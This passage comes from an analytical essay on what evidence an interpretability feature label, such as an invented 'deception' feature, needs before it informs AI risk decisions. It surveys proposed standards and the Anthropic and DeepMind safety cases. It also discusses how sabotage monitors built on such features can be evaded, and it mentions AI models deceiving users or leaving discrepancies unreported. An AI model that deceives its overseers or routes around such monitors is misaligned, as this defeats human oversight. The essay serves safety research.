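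A program can do only part of the work of checking a software flaw. It can rerun an attack and confirm that curl crashes, but the maintainers have to decide whether the crash is a security problem. Of the 45 reports, 41 described real bugs, but curl's maintainers judged only five to be vulnerabilities.

A researcher can make a claim about deception easier to check by narrowing it. In the arithmetic test where Claude Opus 4.6 had a rigged tool, a simple program could count the cases in which the model's answer differed from the tool's and the model didn't say so. That count would be reliable without a reviewer checking each case, but it wouldn't show why the model left the discrepancy out, so it couldn't be treated as a count of deceptions.

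## What a label should have to pass before it informs a risk decision

In 2026, researchers proposed several standards whose main idea is to narrow a claim until someone can test it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, suggests five layers of guardrails for automated labelling. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes a five-tier scale for grading whole methods of interpretation. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais et al., 2026) would require papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to list each safety claim with its evidence. For self-driving cars, *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale et al., 2026) turns safety standards into 19 criteria for judging explanations of what a driving system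 does.

| Proposal | What it applies to | Main demand | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barez and colleagues | Machine-written labels and other automated findings | Blind human review of a sample, repeat labelling, causal checks and published error rates | The finding remains a hypothesis |
| Sanchez and Yu | Methods of interpretation | Five kinds of evidence, ending with a new prediction that an experiment confirms | The method gets a lower grade on that tier |
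| Vishwarupe and colleagues | Safety claims in papers about the most capable models | A list of claims, each with its scope and with evidence that reviewers can inspect | The authors must weaken the claim |
| Priyadershi and colleagues | Explanation methods for self-driving systems | The kind of output that each stage of safety work needs | The method cannot supply the main evidence at that stage |

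All four are proposals, and none has a named adopter, though some build on existing practice. The safety standards behind the driving criteria are published, and NeurIPS has had a reproducibility checklist since 2019.

The closest thing to an adopted standard for labels is Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes it as the first safety case from a leading developer to address misalignment. The analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and covered nine routes to catastrophic harm. Two teams reviewed the report, and Anthropic largely agreed with their criticisms. However, this was a review of one whole argument, and it set no general standard for labels.

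### Evidence of the right kind

Under one of the driving standards, engineers should trace how a triggering condition leads to an error. SHAP, the most common explanation method in self-driving research, ranks the inputs that mattered most. Even an accurate ranking doesn't show the chain of causes. In one test by Priyadershi and colleagues, a change in image brightness threw the planned path off by 32 metres, but SHAP ranked brightness eighth.

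They therefore ask whether a method's output is the right type before asking how good it is. A method gets two points for each criterion its output satisfies, one for a partial match and none for a failure. On the four criteria for identifying hazards, structural causal models (diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects) scored 8 out of 8, while the best method without causal structure scored 3.

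Output of the right type can still be wrong. When the researchers fitted a causal model to real driving clips, it found an effect for only three of seven kinds of disturbance, although a plain comparison of disturbed and undisturbed clips showed an effect for all seven. All four researchers work at NVIDIA and did the scoring themselves, so other people might score differently.

The same check rules out some uses of a feature label. A label written from activating passages describes only an association, so even a perfect detection score could not support a causal claim.

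Barez and colleagues want regulators to distinguish automated hypotheses, which are weak evidence, from validated findings, which have passed human or causal checks. The distinction is useful, but it allows a label to count as validated after a human check alone. Suppose a reviewer reads the passages behind feature 4417 and agrees that they are about deception. The label then counts as validated, although nobody has tested what the feature does, and a committee that sees the word "validated" could easily assume that somebody has. It would be safer to record which claim passed, for example "validated as a description of web text".

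Sanchez and Yu's third tier addresses this kind of misunderstanding by requiring that everyone who uses an interpretation takes its words in the same sense. Their example is "matrix", which means a table of numbers to an engineer and the surroundings of a cell to a biologist. The word "deception" is at least as likely to be misunderstood.

### Checking labels without being led

The first guardrail is expert review of a random sample of the explanations. Barez and colleagues suggest reviewing 5%, for example. The experts shouldn't know which explanations were sampled at random, which an automated check flagged, and which have already passed another test. Otherwise they may be less strict with labels they believe someone else has verified.

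For a large collection, 5% is far too many. On Neuronpedia it would come to about 2.5 million explanations, or some 20 years of work for one reader. A much smaller sample is enough to estimate the error rate. If reviewers check n random labels and find that a share p is wrong, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error is about 13 percentage points for Parkhamchuk and Payne's 50 labels and would be about 5 with 400. The size of the whole collection hardly affects it.

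An error rate for a whole collection of labels is weak evidence about any single label. If one label in 10,000 mentions deception, a random sample of 400 will probably include none that do. People should therefore check every label that someone wants to cite in a risk decision. Barez and colleagues similarly suggest using automation to label many features and having people analyse those with safety-relevant descriptions. The random sample is still useful because it may include an important feature whose label doesn't sound important.

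Two more safeguards need less human time. The labelling system can write each label several times, with different models or settings, and send inconsistent labels for review. It can also label features whose correct description researchers already know, so that every automated finding comes with an estimated error rate. Because models might write misleading labels, auditors would also test the system against attempts to fool it.

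Reviewers can also be too agreeable. In a heart-disease study that Sanchez and Yu describe, biologists judged proposed gene interactions without knowing which were the method's top suggestions, which were middling and which were random. Researchers could test feature labels in a similar way by attaching some to the wrong features without telling reviewers which. If reviewers approved the shuffled labels nearly as often as the real ones, their approval would be little evidence that a label is right.

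The highest tier asks for a new prediction that an experiment then confirms. One of the methods that Sanchez and Yu graded, generative causal testing, closely resembles feature labelling, except that it labels parts of the human brain:

1. Researchers fit a model that predicts a brain region's activity from text.
2. They find the phrases that produce the strongest predicted response, and a language model summarises them as a concept.
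3. A language model writes a new story designed around that concept.
4. People take in the story while a scanner measures whether the region responds.

The method earned the top grade for its experiments but only a partial grade on the other four tiers, partly because the language model might oversimplify or invent the concept. This suggests the tiers work better as a checklist than as a ladder. Yu helped develop all four methods the paper grades, so the grades illustrate the scale but don't test it independently. None of the four methods labels SAE features.

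### Why a warning needs less evidence than a reassurance

People can use a feature as a warning, looking more closely when it is active, or as reassurance, looking less closely or approving a release when it is inactive.

A false warning takes some of a reviewer's time, but the reviewer usually discovers that it was false. Nobody has a reason to recheck a false reassurance, which causes no immediate problems. Weak evidence is therefore much more acceptable for a warning than for a reassurance. In the earlier example, about 4% of the passages that activated feature 4417 were deceptive, so a reviewer would read about 23 flagged passages to find one real case. At ten minutes each, that takes about four hours, which is a reasonable amount of time to spend finding a deceptive model.

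Let D mean that the model deceives someone and A that the feature is active. An active feature is a useful warning as long as P(D | A) is clearly higher than P(D). An inactive feature is reassuring only if the feature is active in nearly every case of deception, so that P(A | D) is close to 1. It proves that the model isn't deceiving anyone only if deception is impossible when the feature is inactive.

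It takes many test cases to support the claim that a feature is active whenever a model deceives someone. If researchers collect n independent cases of deception and the feature is active in all of them, the share of cases it misses could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 30 cases, that limit is 10%, and lowering it to 1% takes 300. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the deceptions that matter. If one team produced all 300 cases by the same training method, they may provide little more evidence than a single case.

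Other proposals make the same distinction for different kinds of evidence. Barez and colleagues recommend models' self-reports for generating hypotheses and rapid triage, but not for establishing that a model has no hidden objectives. Priyadershi and colleagues allow methods with the wrong type of output to screen for problems. SHAP put the actual disturbance among its top five factors in 53% of the failures they checked, so its rankings can help investigators decide where to look first but are not enough to end the search.

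### Anthropic's sketch of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Grosse, in *Anthropic Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, outlined one that would use features for reassurance about sabotage. It is not an official Anthropic plan, and Grosse says that none of the three sketches "fully succeeds" in addressing the risk. The argument runs roughly as follows:

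1. Researchers look for features of high concern, such as "intent to carry out a harmful plan". They use automatic labels and also see which features become active when they instruct or perturb the model to misbehave.
2. They switch these features off in model organisms and check that the dangerous behaviour stops.
3. A red team tries to build a misaligned model that can misbehave in a specific situation without the tests catching it.
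4. The developer monitors the features while people use the model. If features of high concern activate more than a handful of times, it withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one.

From this the developer would conclude that the model cannot sabotage the organisation or undermine its oversight without triggering the monitor.

Readers of the sketch objected that the second step doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Switching a feature off shows that the tested models needed it on the tested occasions. Another model could commit sabotage through a different combination of features, or through a mechanism the SAE doesn't capture. More capable models would presumably have more ways to do it, so the evidence would weaken as the risk grew. This objection seems right to me. The red-team exercise in the third step is a better test, because people are looking for a route around the monitor,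 but it covers only the routes they think of.

*Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* points out that such features would be hard to find in the first place. An SAE generally learns only features that occur in its training data, and a feature for a harmful plan should almost never occur in normal use. Researchers could use transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model did not write. They could also prompt the model to behave badly, but nobody wants a model that will take catastrophic actions on request.

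Features for milder behavior are easier to find. A model may lie harmlessly when it plays a shady car salesman or takes part in the party game Mafia. A "deception" feature learned from these cases might also be active when the model assures a user that sabotaged code is safe. Goldowsky-Dill wants researchers to test whether it is, and expects they could show that this is likely but would struggle to be highly confident.

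One of the people behind the sketch replied that finding features of high concern is an open problem. A rule might have to combine features, for example by raising an alarm when a feature for harmful intent is active and a feature for attributing thoughts to a fictional character is not. That would remove many false alarms from fiction, but it would also miss cases where a model planned real harm while the fiction feature was active for another reason.

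The withdrawal rule also requires an extremely low false alarm rate. Feature 4417 is active on 2% of innocent passages, so it would produce about five false alarms in the first 250, and the developer would have to withdraw every model almost immediately.

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same logical form but used no features. DeepMind argued that a model pursuing hidden aims could cause severe harm only if it had both exceptional stealth and an awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini lacked at least one of them. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers doubted that severe harm requires stealth. Software failures have caused serious damage without anyone hiding anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike affected 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a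 bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

A single good counterexample refutes a claim that harm cannot happen without some precursor. For feature 4417, one confirmed case of deception with the feature inactive would be enough. *The Secret Agenda* has already reported such cases for other deception features.

### What to record, and when a result expires

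A test result applies to a particular model, SAE and setting. Vishwarupe and colleagues would therefore require a scope statement for each safety claim, covering four things:

- which version of the model the researchers tested
- whether they tested it offline or in live use
- which other parts of the system were in place, such as monitoring
- what uncertainty remains, for instance because the model may have recognised the test

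They would also tie the strength of a claim to who can inspect its evidence. A claim gets full weight if its evidence is public, and nearly as much if the evidence would be dangerous to publish but a confidential panel can examine it. If not even a panel can see the evidence, the result can serve as context but not as an argument that a model is safe to release. In their invented example, 90 days of monitoring without a serious incident falls into this last group. A statement that "the deception feature stayed inactive" would also belong there if the developer showed nobody the SAE or the passages.

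The proposal covers only conference papers, but the feature labels most relevant to release decisions appear in system cards. A developer could voluntarily adopt the same inventory for its system cards.

Results should also come with conditions for when to recheck or discard them. Barez and colleagues want regulators to re-evaluate earlier analyses when the labelling pipeline improves or when further training changes the model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* adds that a safety case should state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The paper points out that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence the argument depends on. A gene's evidence code records where a label came from, but a feature label also needs to record what would make it out of date, because models change much faster than genes do.

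### Feature 4417 at each level of claim

Combining these proposals with the experiments described earlier gives a fairly concrete set of demands for the invented "deception" feature:

| Claim | Test | Record | What voids the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead: it may have something to do with deception | None beyond the label and its passages | Model version, SAE, feature number, labelling model and prompt | A switch to a new SAE |
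| Description: it is active on text about deception | New passages across the range of activation, including similar but honest ones, with a blind human check | All of the above, plus the source of the text and the rates of hits and false alarms | A new SAE or further training of the model |
| Causal claim: it makes the model deceive more | Strengthening and weakening it at several strengths on varied prompts, with random directions as a control | All of the above, plus the strengths, layers, prompts and unsuccessful runs | A new SAE or further training of the model |
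| Safety claim: the model does not deceive its users | Many known cases of this model deceiving users, from several teams; a search for deception while the feature is inactive; behavioural tests | All of the above, plus how many transcripts people examined, flagged and discarded, and which tools and safeguards the model had | A new model version, a new kind of use, or one confirmed deception with the feature inactive |

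A label from an old SAE can't serve even as a lead in a new one, because feature numbers are arbitrary. Feature 4417 in the new SAE will be some other direction, perhaps one for football scores. Researchers can look for the closest match to the old feature, but they would have to test it like any other feature. The old results remain valid as long as the team keeps using the old SAE on the unchanged model.

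Further training matters less for a label used as a lead, which only has to be worth investigating. If the label is used as a description, a program can repeat most of the test after further training with little effort. Causal claims are the most easily invalidated by further training, as the changes during Claude Mythos Preview's post-training showed.

The similar but honest passages matter most in the second row. In the third, weakening the feature matters as much as strengthening it, as the "unsafe and risky code" feature showed.

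Passing the tests in the last row wouldn't prove the safety claim as worded. If the feature were active in all 300 varied cases of deception and stayed inactive in later use, a careful developer could write that it would probably have caught at least 99% of any deceptions like those tested. A committee can weigh that claim, but it is weaker than "the model does not deceive its users".

### Objections to strict standards

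Strict standards might delay a real warning, and the delay could be worse than a false alarm. For example, a feature labelled "hiding evidence" might activate while a model edits its own logs, and the company might wait for steering experiments before reacting.

The answer is that a lead needs no tests, and people can act on one without claiming to have proved anything. If the chance that a warning is real is p, the harm that acting would prevent is L and the cost of acting is C, then acting is worthwhile when

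p × L > C

With p at about 4%, the harm must be more than about 23 times the downside of acting. Reading a transcript easily meets that condition, and pausing a training run for a day may well meet it. Permanently withdrawing a widely used model probably requires better evidence. The company's explanation should match what it knows, for example "we paused because a feature we don't yet understand was active".

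Time is a more serious problem at the upper levels. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, and Anthropic's pilot report took half a year. If every new version of a model voids the results, a review could easily finish after the company has replaced the model. Developers can reduce this problem by rerunning the same test cases on each version, so that people have to study only the results that changed. Reviewers are scarce enough that even this could be difficult.

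Another objection is that high standards for labels would leave decisions to behavioural tests, which are weak evidence too. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides an objective throughout its tests produces the same record as a model that never had one. They accept behavioural tests for questions such as whether a model is biased or has a certain ability, but not for showing that it has no hidden objectives. They also concede that interpretability isn't yet mature enough to show that by itself.

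Their solution is a voluntary pilot in which an independent verifier tries to reproduce three lines of evidence about one narrow claim, such as "the model reliably refuses to help with making biological weapons":

- A probe on the model's activity must predict which prompts call for the behaviour. Given one prompt of each kind, it must score the right one higher at least 95% of the time.
- Disabling the components that supposedly produce the behaviour must reduce it by a set amount.
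- A comparison with an earlier version must show that the mechanism appeared during safety training.

Someone other than the developer would set the minimum scores, and the verifier would publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. Both rules are also good for feature labels, because a developer that chooses its threshold after seeing the results, or reports only the features that worked, can make almost any label look reliable.

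The pilot would not settle the hardest cases, though, because it accepts only claims that a verifier can check on a set of test prompts. That excludes "the model has no hidden objectives". Even the best probe that Seth and Sankarapu cite caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, most of its alarms would be false. They suggest that if the pilot fails, governments should ask developers for narrower claims instead of accepting weaker proof. That seems a sensible rule for labels too. Two weak pieces of evidence can support each other, but much less if both would miss the same hidden behaviour.

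The last objection is that usefulness matters more than any graded standard of proof. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now measures progress by results on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real safety problem. The team also recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning.

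Critics reply that a proxy can become the goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the pragmatic approach but warns that the more researchers optimise a proxy task, the further it is likely to drift from what it was meant to measure. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is harsher, arguing that optimising the metric ends up replacing the effort to understand the model.

I think the pragmatic view is mostly right when a feature is used for warnings. A team choosing a monitor needs to know its hit and false alarm rates on this model, and can ignore the label. If feature 4417 detects more of the model's known deceptions than a simple probe does, it doesn't matter whether the feature is labelled "deception" or "accounting". The same result is much less helpful for reassurance, because a proxy task contains only deceptions that researchers already know how to produce and recognise.
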